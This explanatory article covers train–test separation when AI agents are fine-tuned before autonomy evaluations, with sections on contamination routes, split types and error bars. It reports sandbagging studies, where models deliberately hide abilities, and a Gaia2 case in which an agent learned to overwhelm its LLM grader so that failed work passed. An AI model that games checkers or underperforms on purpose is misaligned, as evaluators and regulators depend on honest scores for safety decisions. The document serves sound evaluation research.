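# Train–test separation when AI agents are fine-tuned before a capability evaluation

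## Why models are fine-tuned before an autonomy test, and how test tasks leak into training

An autonomy test measures how much work an AI system can finish by itself. The evaluator gives a language model a set of multi-step tasks to complete on a computer without human help, and the share it completes is its autonomy score. Some evaluators first train the model further on similar tasks, because a model straight from its developer can fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. If the practice tasks are too close to the scored ones, however, a high score may reflect little more than that practice. Machine learning has long had a rule against testing on training data, but the rule is harder to follow with agent tasks, because two tasks with no wording in common can still share a website, a code repository, a set of tools or a scoring program.

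### An agent at work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works and discusses several of its tasks. One involves Django, a framework for building websites. Django's login code queried the user database even when nobody had supplied a username. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the repair. It might list the files, search for the login function, open the right file, add two lines that return early when the username or password is missing, and submit the change. The result depends on hidden tests. Some fail on the old code and pass only if the repair works, and others check that nothing else broke.

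The agent is the model working in this loop. Its environment is the software it acts on, here a sealed-off copy of the repository with its files and running processes. The scaffold is the program around the model, which passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output and keeps the history. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical scaffold, with shell commands, an edit command that replaces a range of lines, search utilities, and a submit command that ends the run.

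A trajectory is the full record of one run. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) writes it as τ = (d, y₁, o₁, …, y_T, o_T), where d is the issue description, each y is the model's reasoning and action, and each o is what the environment returned. The paper also separates the parts of a task that a solver may see (the issue, the repository and the environment) from those it may not (the tests and the reference fix). Contamination is the presence of test tasks, their solutions or close equivalents in training data, which undoes that separation.

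### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are recorded trajectories, and the model learns to reproduce each response given everything that came before it. Training minimises the average of −log π(y_t | h_t), where y_t is the recorded response at turn t, h_t is the history up to that turn, and π is the probability the model assigns to the response.

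Those recordings can come from the model being trained or from a stronger one. Golubev and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it ten times on 7,249 repair tasks. They kept the 6,548 runs whose changes passed the tests and trained the model on them once, ignoring any step that had triggered a formatting error. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a stronger "teacher" model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, makes the attempts, and a smaller student trains on the ones that succeeded. Both methods leave a file of recordings that an auditor can search, but a teacher's recordings don't include the data the teacher was trained on, which is often held by another company.

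Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Golubev and colleagues sampled ten attempts per task and gave each a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 if not, with a penalty for very long runs. They then subtracted the group's mean from each reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of ten attempts pass and no penalty applies, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success counts +2 and each failure −0.5. If all ten earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Such training leaves behind a list of tasks, a checker, and many attempts that the developer may or may not have kept. These records don't have to include the reference fix, so a search for its text can find nothing even though the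 model practised the task many times.

### Why an evaluator would tune first

The untuned Qwen model solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified. Golubev and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor instruction following, which produced incorrectly formatted commands. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successes raised the figure to 20%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 39%. An evaluator who had stopped at 11% would have badly underestimated what a competent team could achieve with the same weights.

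Fine-tuning a model before a test to bring out what it can do is a form of elicitation, as are prompting and giving it tools. The term doesn't quite fit here. Given ten tries at each task, the untuned model solved 31% of tasks at least once, so some of the later ability was already there. After all the training it solved 58%, and that increase looks more like teaching than bringing out existing ability. This is acceptable if evaluators want to know what a model could do after plausible further training, which is the aim of the elicitation guidelines from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities.

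Fixing a model's output format does not guarantee a better score. In *MAG*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to operate websites. This raised the share of its steps that were valid from 19% to about 97%, but its success rate fell from 8.0% to 6.9% because the tuned model had learned to declare tasks finished too early. The large commercial models in the same experiment needed much less repair, since 88% to nearly 100% of their steps were valid without tuning.

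For those models, the stronger reasons to fine-tune are that they may refuse tasks or hide their abilities. A model that declines a task on ethical grounds scores zero on it, however capable it is. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes earlier work in which Hofstätter and colleagues built models with deliberately hidden abilities. They found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover those abilities, and they recommended fine-tuning. The newer paper matches fine-tuning's results by intervening on the model's internal activations instead, so fine-tuning may not remain the only strong method.

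### Two ways to get the score wrong

Errors in the score matter because legal obligations and safety decisions can depend on it. If a rule requires stricter security for any model that completes half of a given set of tasks, a model scoring 55% faces obligations that one scoring 45% does not, and a few leaked tasks or a poor scaffold can determine which side of the threshold a model falls on. Regulators and companies already rely on such measurements. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes model evaluation part of assessing systemic risk, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its results as an input to deployment and safety decisions.

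A score can be too low because the elicitation was weak, which is called under-elicitation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that when models hide their abilities, a developer may release a dangerous model with fewer safeguards than it needs. A score can also be too high because the model trained on the test. This error also causes harm, though perhaps not in a single case, since it pushes a safety rule toward caution. An inflated score leads to controls that the model's ability does not warrant and makes comparisons between models unreliable. It also lets any developer with an unwelcome result dismiss it by claiming that the test had leaked.

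The two errors can occur together. If a model trained on some test tasks and refused others, its total score may happen to be close to its true ability, and neither error can be detected from the total alone. Faulty checkers also make scores too high or too low. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken, some because their tests are too strict and reject working repairs, and others because their tests check too little and accept incomplete ones.

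Fine-tuning corrects underestimates of a model's ability but can also cause overestimates. More training on tasks closer to the test will nearly always raise the score, and an outsider can't tell from the increase alone which of the two has happened.

### Eight routes from test to training

The simplest leak occurs when the same task appears in both the test and the training data. For example, the training file might contain a successful trajectory for the Django login repair used in the test. Comparing labels can miss the duplicate because datasets label tasks in different ways. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, drew on three sources whose naming schemes could never match the test's, so it treats the absence of matching labels as weak evidence that the tasks don't overlap.

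A reworded test task is harder to find in training data than an exact copy. For example, a training item might ask the agent to skip the user lookup when a login form arrives blank, and need the same two-line repair as the test task. An item is a near-duplicate of the test task if only names, numbers or a little wording differ. It is a semantic duplicate if its description is wholly different but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test task. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that filters that look for shared strings miss paraphrases.

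Test tasks can also leak into training through shared templates. *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025) reports that WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of working websites, has 812 tasks but only 190 templates. One task asks for the best-selling product of 2022, and changing the year gives another task that is solved through the same menus. Of the paper's 165 evaluation tasks, 117 shared a template with a training task. In the experiment by Gan and colleagues, 159 of 174 did. Their best tuned model solved 13.8% of those 159 tasks. It solved one of the 15 tasks with unfamiliar templates, no more than before reinforcement learning. The unfamiliar tasks do not seem to have been harder, since GPT-5.5, which had no training on any of them, solved seven. But 15 tasks are so few that a model with a true success rate of 13.8% would solve one or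 none of them more than a third of the time, and Gan and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion.

Different tasks can also draw on the same repository or database. *Arctic-SWE* found Flask, a web framework and one of the test's 12 repositories, in its own training data, though with different repairs. A single row of this kind can hardly matter, but deep familiarity with a codebase changes how an agent works. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) disguised the file and class names in repositories and gave an agent a Django task in both forms. The agent went almost straight to the faulty code in the original and finished in 37 actions, but it needed 217 to arrive at the same change in the disguised version. Most tests limit the number of steps, so a saving that large could turn a failure into a pass.

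A shared tool interface is a more debatable leak, because teaching a model to use the tools is half the purpose of elicitation. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained a small model on map queries and calculations with a fixed set of tools until it was nearly perfect. They then kept a familiar tool's name but rewrote its description to forbid its use. After 800 steps of supervised fine-tuning, accuracy was 50 points below the baseline for the ordinary setting, compared with 30 points below for the untuned model. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better, and trivial format changes did little harm under either training method. So part of the apparent skill with tools depended on particular names, and a test that reuses those names will overstate that skill.

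Test content can leak into a student model through a teacher model's output, even when nothing in the student's training data matches a test task. For example, a student might train on repairs written by a commercial model that has already seen the Django fix. Training on a stronger model's output is common. In a comparison by Golubev and colleagues, six of nine specialised coding agents had learned this way. Mansurov and colleagues tested this kind of leakage outside agent work. They fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and then trained students only on the teachers' unrelated output. Students' GPQA scores rose by an average of 3.2 points when that output was sequences of numbers, and by 4.8 when it was answers to everyday instructions. The result for number sequences is weak evidence of leakage, because the one student also tested with a teacher that had not been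 trained on GPQA showed most of the gain anyway. When that student trained on answers to everyday instructions, it gained 5 points from the contaminated teacher and none from the clean one, so the transfer looks real in that case.

Training and test may also share a checker. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for digital assistants, used its own scoring program as the reward in reinforcement learning. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model that did part of the grading and caused it to pass failed work. The developers noticed and fixed the checker. Otherwise, an agent trained this way would have used the same trick in the test, and the same checker would have rewarded it even on tasks the agent had never seen.

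The last route needs no test task in the training data. Developers try a version, look at the test score, adjust, and try again, until they have fitted the system to that test. They usually guard against this by dividing the tasks into a training set for changing the model, a development set for choosing between versions, and a test set that is held out, meaning hidden from the model and its developers, until the final score. Golubev and colleagues monitored their training on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which they reported the final result. In the last stage of training, the score on that benchmark rose by 3.3 points, while on two sets of newer tasks it fell by 1.5 and rose by 0.5. The newer sets are noisy enough that the difference may be due to chance, and the model's score on them more than doubled over the whole of training, so most of the gain did not come from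 fitting the model to the test. Scaffolds can also overfit. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tuned scaffolds automatically on 45 command-line tasks and used 10 more to pick the best version, but found no average gain on 34 held-out tasks.

### Before fine-tuning begins

Even if an evaluator closes all eight routes, the score may still be contaminated, because the base model's original training data may have included the test. SWE-bench Verified is drawn from public repositories, which are standard training material. OpenAI used one model to question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given a fragment of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the early return and the condition that triggers it. Gemini reproduced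 the fix for a different Django bug from the task's identifier alone.

Recall of this sort proves exposure but does not show how much that exposure raised the score. OpenAI's best evidence on the size of the effect is 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task never mentions, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from a later version of Django. A human engineer who knew Django well might have remembered it too. Knowledge of a popular codebase and knowledge of the test overlap here, and careful selection of the fine-tuning data cannot separate them.

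## What a split by item, task family, environment or tool lets a score show

An evaluator usually can't choose a base model's original training data, but can choose which tasks to fine-tune it on before the test. That choice determines what the score is evidence of. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on testing language software, published between 1981 and 2024. A recurring concern in those papers is that the split between training and test data determines which kind of generalisation (success on cases outside the training data) a test measures. Random splits can make results look too good.

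Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to process refunds in a copy of an online shop. The evaluator could test it on other refunds in that shop, on a different job there such as correcting stock levels, on refunds in another company's shop, on the same shop with unfamiliar commands, or on a very different task such as repairing code. All five success rates would be accurate, but they could differ enormously.

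| What the evaluator holds out | What the score can support | What the model may still have practised |
|---|---|---|
| Items | It can do more tasks of the kinds it practised | The method, the environment and the tools |
| Task families | It can do new kinds of task in a familiar setting | The environment and the tools |
| Environments | It can work in software that is new to it | The tools, and perhaps the kinds of task |
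| Tools | It can work through an unfamiliar interface | The kinds of task, and perhaps the environment |
| Domains | Its skill carries over to another field of work | General habits, such as planning and output format |

### From new items to new domains

A split by item is the weakest of these splits, but it can still expose rote learning. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) built 16 simple video games, with a program that could generate unlimited new levels for each. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. Agents with small training sets did much worse on the new levels, and some games needed as many as 10,000 training levels before the gap closed. In another experiment, agents that always played the levels in the same order became competent at the first several,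 but a random order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game. An agent that does well on a split by item has mastered the levels that one generator produces, which is narrower than being good at video games.

ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, shows what an item split can miss. It has six types of task, such as heating or cleaning an object, and its official test uses new rooms and new instances of the same six types. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its score on that test from 29.9% to 94.1%, above the 89.6% of a hand-written expert program. They argued that the test was too close to the training data, and built a harder one by holding out whole groups of tasks. But they trained on the easy groups and held out the hard ones, so a lower score on the held-out tasks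 could reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. Running the untuned model on both sets of tasks would help to separate the two effects.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends strictly separating training and test data by environment as well as by task, ideally with different websites, task types and difficulty levels in the test. Evaluators also need to define "new environment". *MemCo* (2026), a paper on agents that pool their memories, sorts ALFWorld's tasks into kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. It counts a room type as unseen if the agent under test gained no experience there, and treats unfamiliar layouts separately. An agent's first kitchen can therefore count as unseen even when the agent has access to what other agents learned in kitchens. A fine-tuned student model whose teacher practised in the test environment is in a similar position. Measuring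 how much of a fine-tuning gain survives in new software requires an experiment.

Few evaluators hold out tools. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), which studies how to make agents unlearn information, did so to check that its training had not damaged tool use in general. It used 40 tasks with four kinds of tool that were absent from the relevant stage of training: an airline-booking system, a project workspace, a spreadsheet tool and a mock command line. The trained model beat the base model by 7.5 points, or three tasks out of 40. The paper makes no claim about long or open-ended work.

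### The broader the claim, the stranger the test

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) turns these distinctions into a rule that the more general the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the more its held-out tasks should differ from the training tasks. The paper distinguishes four levels of generality. A benchmark for one fixed distribution of problems, such as American grade-school mathematics, needs only new problems from that distribution. A benchmark for a single job, such as booking flights, needs problems from a shifted distribution, because a useful agent must still work when the airline redesigns its site. A benchmark for a whole domain, such as web browsing, needs types of task absent from the training tasks, and a benchmark for general-purpose agents needs entire domains absent from them.

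Kapoor and colleagues then checked 17 agent benchmarks against the rule and found that five had an adequate held-out set. Seven of the other 12 had no held-out set at all. The five were the single benchmark at the first level, three of the six for a single job, and one of the eight for a whole domain. Neither of the two general-purpose benchmarks had an adequate set. The domain-wide benchmark that passed was Mind2Web, a test of web agents that withholds two top-level categories of website, Information and Service. ALFWorld failed because of the problem that Ferraz and colleagues later encountered, and Kapoor and colleagues suggested the remedy that Ferraz and colleagues adopted, which was to hold out some of the task types. SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, failed because its held-out repositories were too similar to its training repositories.

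Many benchmark designers don't say in their papers how general an ability they mean to measure, so Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess. A benchmark that failed might have passed if they had placed it one level lower. They also gave credit to designers who only intended to build a suitable held-out set. The survey dates from July 2024 and some of these benchmarks have changed since, so the counts are better evidence of how designers thought about the problem than of the current state of any one benchmark.

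Kapoor and colleagues' case study concerns the website tasks in WebArena. The leading agent at the time, STeP, solved 35.8% of them, over 10 points more than its nearest rival and more than twice the best result in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written policies for the particular tasks in the benchmark. For instance, several tasks require visiting a user's profile on a copy of Reddit, and STeP did this by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. The policy fails if the site changes its address scheme, and it doesn't work on sites that use a different one. Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse anyone of cheating, since STeP's developers wanted to show how to combine policies for tasks known in advance. But someone choosing a web agent from the leaderboard would have learned little about how STeP would do on other sites. Kapoor and colleagues expect that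 its score would have been drastically lower on new websites, though they did not test this.

In the STeP case, people wrote the shortcuts by hand, so anyone can find them by reading the code. Fine-tuning can put the same shortcuts into a model's weights, where nobody can read them. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one sound benchmark is easier than inspecting every agent. Fine-tuning complicates this view, because a designer can withhold tasks but can't know which other tasks an evaluator will later use for training. Whoever assembles the training data therefore has to keep it separate from the test tasks.

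### Dividing the tasks

Labels such as "family" and "environment" leave room for argument about where one ends and the next begins. A more mechanical way to divide tasks is to record what they have in common and keep connected tasks together:

1. For every candidate task, whether for training or for the test, write down its template, its code repository or website, its database, its tool schema (the names and formats of the commands available to the agent) and its solution.
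2. Link any two tasks that share one of these.
3. Put tasks in the same group if a chain of links connects them.
4. Assign each group as a whole, at random, to training, development or test. Place the largest groups first, so that the sets come out near their intended sizes.
5. Record the assignment before any training starts, and remove from all other fine-tuning data whatever links to a test group.

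The third step matters because tasks can be linked indirectly. Suppose task A repairs the login page of a Django site, task B adds a date filter to the same site, and task C adds a date filter to an unrelated program. A and C have nothing in common, but if A goes into training and C into the test, B can't safely go in either set. The agent would learn the method for C if it trained on B, and it would have already trained on B's repository if B were in the test.

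Chains can also make the procedure fail. If all 120 tasks in a test use a terminal, the terminal alone links them all into a single group that can't be divided. The simplest fix is to stop counting the terminal as a link and make it a condition of the claim, so that the score describes what the model can do at a terminal. This is reasonable for a tool the model would also have in real use, but not for a shared solution. A quick check is to rerun some test tasks with the commands renamed and redescribed, since Lv and colleagues found that skill with tools can depend on familiar names.

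Sometimes only a few tasks hold a large group together. One task that copies an address from a shop to a discussion forum will merge every shop task with every forum task, and deleting it restores two groups. Weak links are harder to judge. Under a strict reading, the one training example *Arctic-SWE* has from the Flask repository would link its whole training set to the test. An evaluator could reasonably set a minimum below which a shared repository doesn't count, while always counting shared templates and solutions. The evaluator has to make these decisions before anyone sees a score, because otherwise they can try several groupings and keep the one that gives the preferred answer.

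A large benchmark can contain very few separate groups of tasks to divide between training and test. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has at most 12 if tasks from the same repository are kept together.

### One model, two scores

In a hypothetical test of 120 tasks, divided into 12 families of ten, an untuned model solves 30%. A rule requires stricter safeguards for any model that solves at least 50%. Fine-tuning adds 5 percentage points in every family because the model formats its commands correctly and no longer gives up early. It gains another 25 points in the families it practised during fine-tuning.

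An evaluator who splits by item trains on five tasks from each family and tests on the other five. Every test task then belongs to a practised family, and the score is 30 + 5 + 25 = 60%. An evaluator who splits by family trains on six whole families, tests on the other six, and gets 30 + 5 = 35%. Both start from the same model and use 60 tasks for training and 60 for testing, but only the first finds that the safeguards apply.

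Both calculated their scores correctly. The 60% is a fair estimate of what the model can do after training on these 12 kinds of work, and a regulator might want that number if they feared that a user would train the model on exactly those kinds. It is misleading only when someone presents it as the model's success rate on agent tasks in general, for which 35% is a much better estimate.

Real splits often separate task families only partly. If a share f of the test tasks come from practised families, the expected score is 35 + 25f percent, which reaches the threshold when f is 0.6. In Gan and colleagues' WebArena experiment, the share was 91%, counted by template. The same share in this example would give a score of about 58%, nearly as high as with a split that ignored families.

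An evaluator can get both scores from one training run by training on half the tasks in six of the families, then testing separately on the other half and on the six families the model never practised. In the example the results are 60% and 35%, and the 25-point gap measures how much the model gained from training on other tasks in the same family. The evaluator should also run both tests on the untuned model. If that model scores 30% on each, the gap isn't due to one set being harder.

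### Sixty tasks that count as sixteen

The family split gives a less precise estimate. For a test of n independent tasks with success rate p, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 35% on 60 tasks, it is 6.2 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 12 points either way. But tasks from one family aren't independent. A model that can't find the shop's refund page will probably fail all ten refund tasks, so the last nine failures add little information.

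Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, borrows a correction for this from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks i and j in the same family. If tasks in a family tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they don't, the products cancel and the result is the same as the ordinary formula's.

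With families of equal size m, and a correlation ρ between scores in the same family, each product averages ρ times the variance of a single score. There are n(m − 1) such pairs, so the formula reduces to SE² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. For families of ten and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 60 test tasks therefore carry as much information as 60/3.7, or about 16, independent ones, and the margin grows by a factor of √3.7, from 12 points to 23. The true rate could be from 12% to 58%, so a score of 35% doesn't establish that the model is below the 50% threshold. Even this range is too narrow, because the multiplier 1.96 assumes many families. For six families, the standard adjustment replaces it with 2.57, which increases the margin to about 30 points.

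The correlation of 0.3 is invented, but effects of this size occur in practice. Miller found that, for Anthropic models, the clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on a set of school reading questions, 1.88 times on mathematics problems translated into many languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a design effect of 3.5, close to the one in the example. Miller recommends that evaluators publish the number of groups beside the number of questions. Many still publish no error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library that calculates them.

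Adding tasks to the same six families would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.3, six families can never give more precision than 20 independent tasks, however many tasks each contains. The evaluator would need 222 test tasks in about 22 families, or 60 families with one task each, to get back to a margin of 12 points. Rerunning every task several times averages out chance differences between attempts, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from which families ended up in the test. Reruns can also be expensive, since Kapoor and colleagues estimated that a single run of one coding agent on the full SWE-bench, with over 2,000 tasks and a limit of $4 on each, would cost more than $8,000.

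The wide margin applies when the claim is about kinds of work in general, not just the 12 families tested. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the American standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second has wider error bars because it includes the chance involved in choosing the questions, so two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. An item split falls between these two cases. Its tasks are a sample, but the claim covers only its 12 families, so the design effect doesn't apply and a margin of about 12 points is right. NIST also describes statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and can narrow the wider intervals, but they require more assumptions about the data.

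The gain from fine-tuning is easier to measure than the score. If the tuned and untuned models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can take the difference on each task, which cancels much of the variation caused by some task families being harder than others. Miller gives a formula for the clustered standard error in this case too. But a precise estimate of the gain doesn't show whether the model is above or below a threshold.

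### Looking at the test more than once

All these margins assume that nobody used the test to choose the model. Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, and developers may be tempted to test them all and report the best score. If 20 checkpoints have the same true rate and their scores vary independently around it, the highest score will on average exceed that rate by about 1.9 standard errors. With a true rate of 35% and a standard error of 6.2 points, the expected highest score is between 46% and 47%.

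Checkpoints' scores on the same test don't vary independently, because the checkpoints tend to fail the same tasks. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large, or about 6 points. Conditions were closer to independence on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could enter several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Its own experiment with several private versions showed that a company could gain an advantage this way even when the versions were identical.

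Picking the best of 20 finished models inflates the test score less than repeatedly adjusting one model in response to its score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much such feedback can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could truly beat 50%. They looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation also held up in the held-out set, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, because using that set to choose attributes had turned it into training data. A developer who tries different mixtures of trajectories and keeps each change that raises the test score is also training on the test set, though more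 slowly.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a scoring service that limits what a developer can learn from each submission. The service compares each new score with the developer's previous best. If the new score is higher by a set margin, the service releases it, rounded. If not, it repeats the old one. A margin of 5 points hides small chance gains from the developer and lets the published score rise only about 20 times, however many versions are submitted. Another version of the service sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. If two checkpoints had different results on 12 of 60 tasks, the new one would need to solve at least four more tasks than the old one for its score to be released.

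The other remedy is Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, which works as follows:

1. The developer submits a model, and the service computes its score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold (4 points in the experiment, blurred with a little random noise), the service returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two agree.
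3. If they differ by more, the service returns the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the service stops answering.

On the random data this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

Neither the Ladder nor the reusable holdout suits a small agent test. Blum and Hardt's guarantee for the Ladder limits the error to the order of (log k/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test items. Ignoring constants, the limit for 20 submissions is about 9 points with 4,000 items, the number in their main simulation, and 37 points with 60. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improved the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness, but for 60 tasks this only reduces that factor from 0.26 to 0.19. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found an attack that badly overfits the Ladder when the sample is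 small, and proposed releasing a resampled estimate instead of the actual score. The proof for the reusable holdout requires at least 480 independent tasks to keep a held-out score within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, and considerably more for a long series of queries.

A family split can also use up the reusable holdout's budget even when the developer has done nothing wrong. In the 120-task example, the model scores about 60% in its training families and 35% in the test families, so the gap exceeds the threshold and uses up budget on every query. The theorem allows any other dataset in place of the training data, and a set of development families would work better, since the model hasn't been trained on those either.

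Reusing a test set does not always do much harm. Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle competition, with 1,785 submissions scored on 3,600 public test items. The ordinary leaderboard had hardly overfitted, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. They suggest that competitors who take notice only of clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule. But a test with 3,600 items has a standard error below one point, so selecting the best of many submissions can raise the score only a little by chance. With 60 tasks in six families the gain from chance can be much larger, and it is safer to choose the checkpoint, the scaffold and the stopping point on development families and then run the test once. If that run exposes a fault that requires more training, the next score needs new test families, which somebody has to design, whereas a program can generate new items in minutes.

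## Experiments that train in one environment and test in another

The last example used an invented gap of 25 points between practised and unpractised task families. Several research groups have fine-tuned a model in one environment and tested it in others, and some of the gaps they measured are far larger.

### Five environments, trained one at a time

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model in each of five text environments, then tested every copy in all five. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft; BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions; and ALFWorld, the household simulation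 from the previous section. The table shows the 7B model's scores before training and the change, in points, after training in each environment. All figures are averages over eight attempts per task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training (%) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
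| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Gains in the training environment ranged from 15 to 65 points and averaged 41. In the other four environments, the average change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7, with an overall mean of 3.4, so about a twelfth of the gain transferred. The 3B model's averages were similar, at 51 points in the training environment and 3.3 elsewhere.

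Suppose an evaluator had fine-tuned the 7B model in ALFWorld. An item split would give a score of 92%. An environment split over the other four environments would give 43%, up from 40% before training.

If the hardest tasks in an environment are saved for the test, the score will still include most of what the model learned about that one environment. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how often the untrained 7B model solved them, and trained only on the easy ones. In WebShop, this raised the score on hard tasks from 17.4% to 77.5%, while training on hard tasks raised it to 81.4%. Across the five environments, training on easy tasks raised the hard-task score by an average of 40 points, compared with 45 for training on hard tasks. In ALFWorld, a 7B model trained only on easy tasks solved 90% of the hard ones. Difficulty alone therefore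 seems unlikely to cause a large drop in the stricter ALFWorld test by Ferraz and colleagues, which changed difficulty and type of task together.

The largest loss in the table came from training on BabyAI, which cut the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. They say the agent came to depend on the list, which WebShop doesn't provide. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%. Repeating the test averages out random variation in testing but not in training, so any single result in the table is weak evidence.

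Training on SearchQA raised the agent's WebShop score by 18.5 points, the largest gain outside the training environment. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. After training, it searched for the key details and picked the right item from the results. The two environments share no template, database or solution, so the linking procedure described earlier would allow one to be used for training and the other for testing. That seems right, because knowing how to search is a real ability that the model would also have in a new shop.

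### Losses outside the training environment

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), with three random seeds for each. The original model could do almost nothing in SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on a mixture of recorded trajectories. From that starting point, reinforcement learning raised the score in the training environment by 20 to 61 points and lowered it in all the others, by an average of about 4 points across the 12 combinations of training and test environments.

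Apparent similarity between two environments was a poor predictor of how much training in one lowered the score in the other, so evaluators can't yet rank held-out environments by how different they seem. SciWorld's tasks resemble ALFWorld's, with more tools and longer procedures, yet training in ALFWorld cut the SciWorld score from 18% to 10%, while training on the Sokoban puzzle cut it only to 13%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves other skills better in environments that make the agent read more at each step and plan further ahead, but they tested only four environments and call the evidence indicative.

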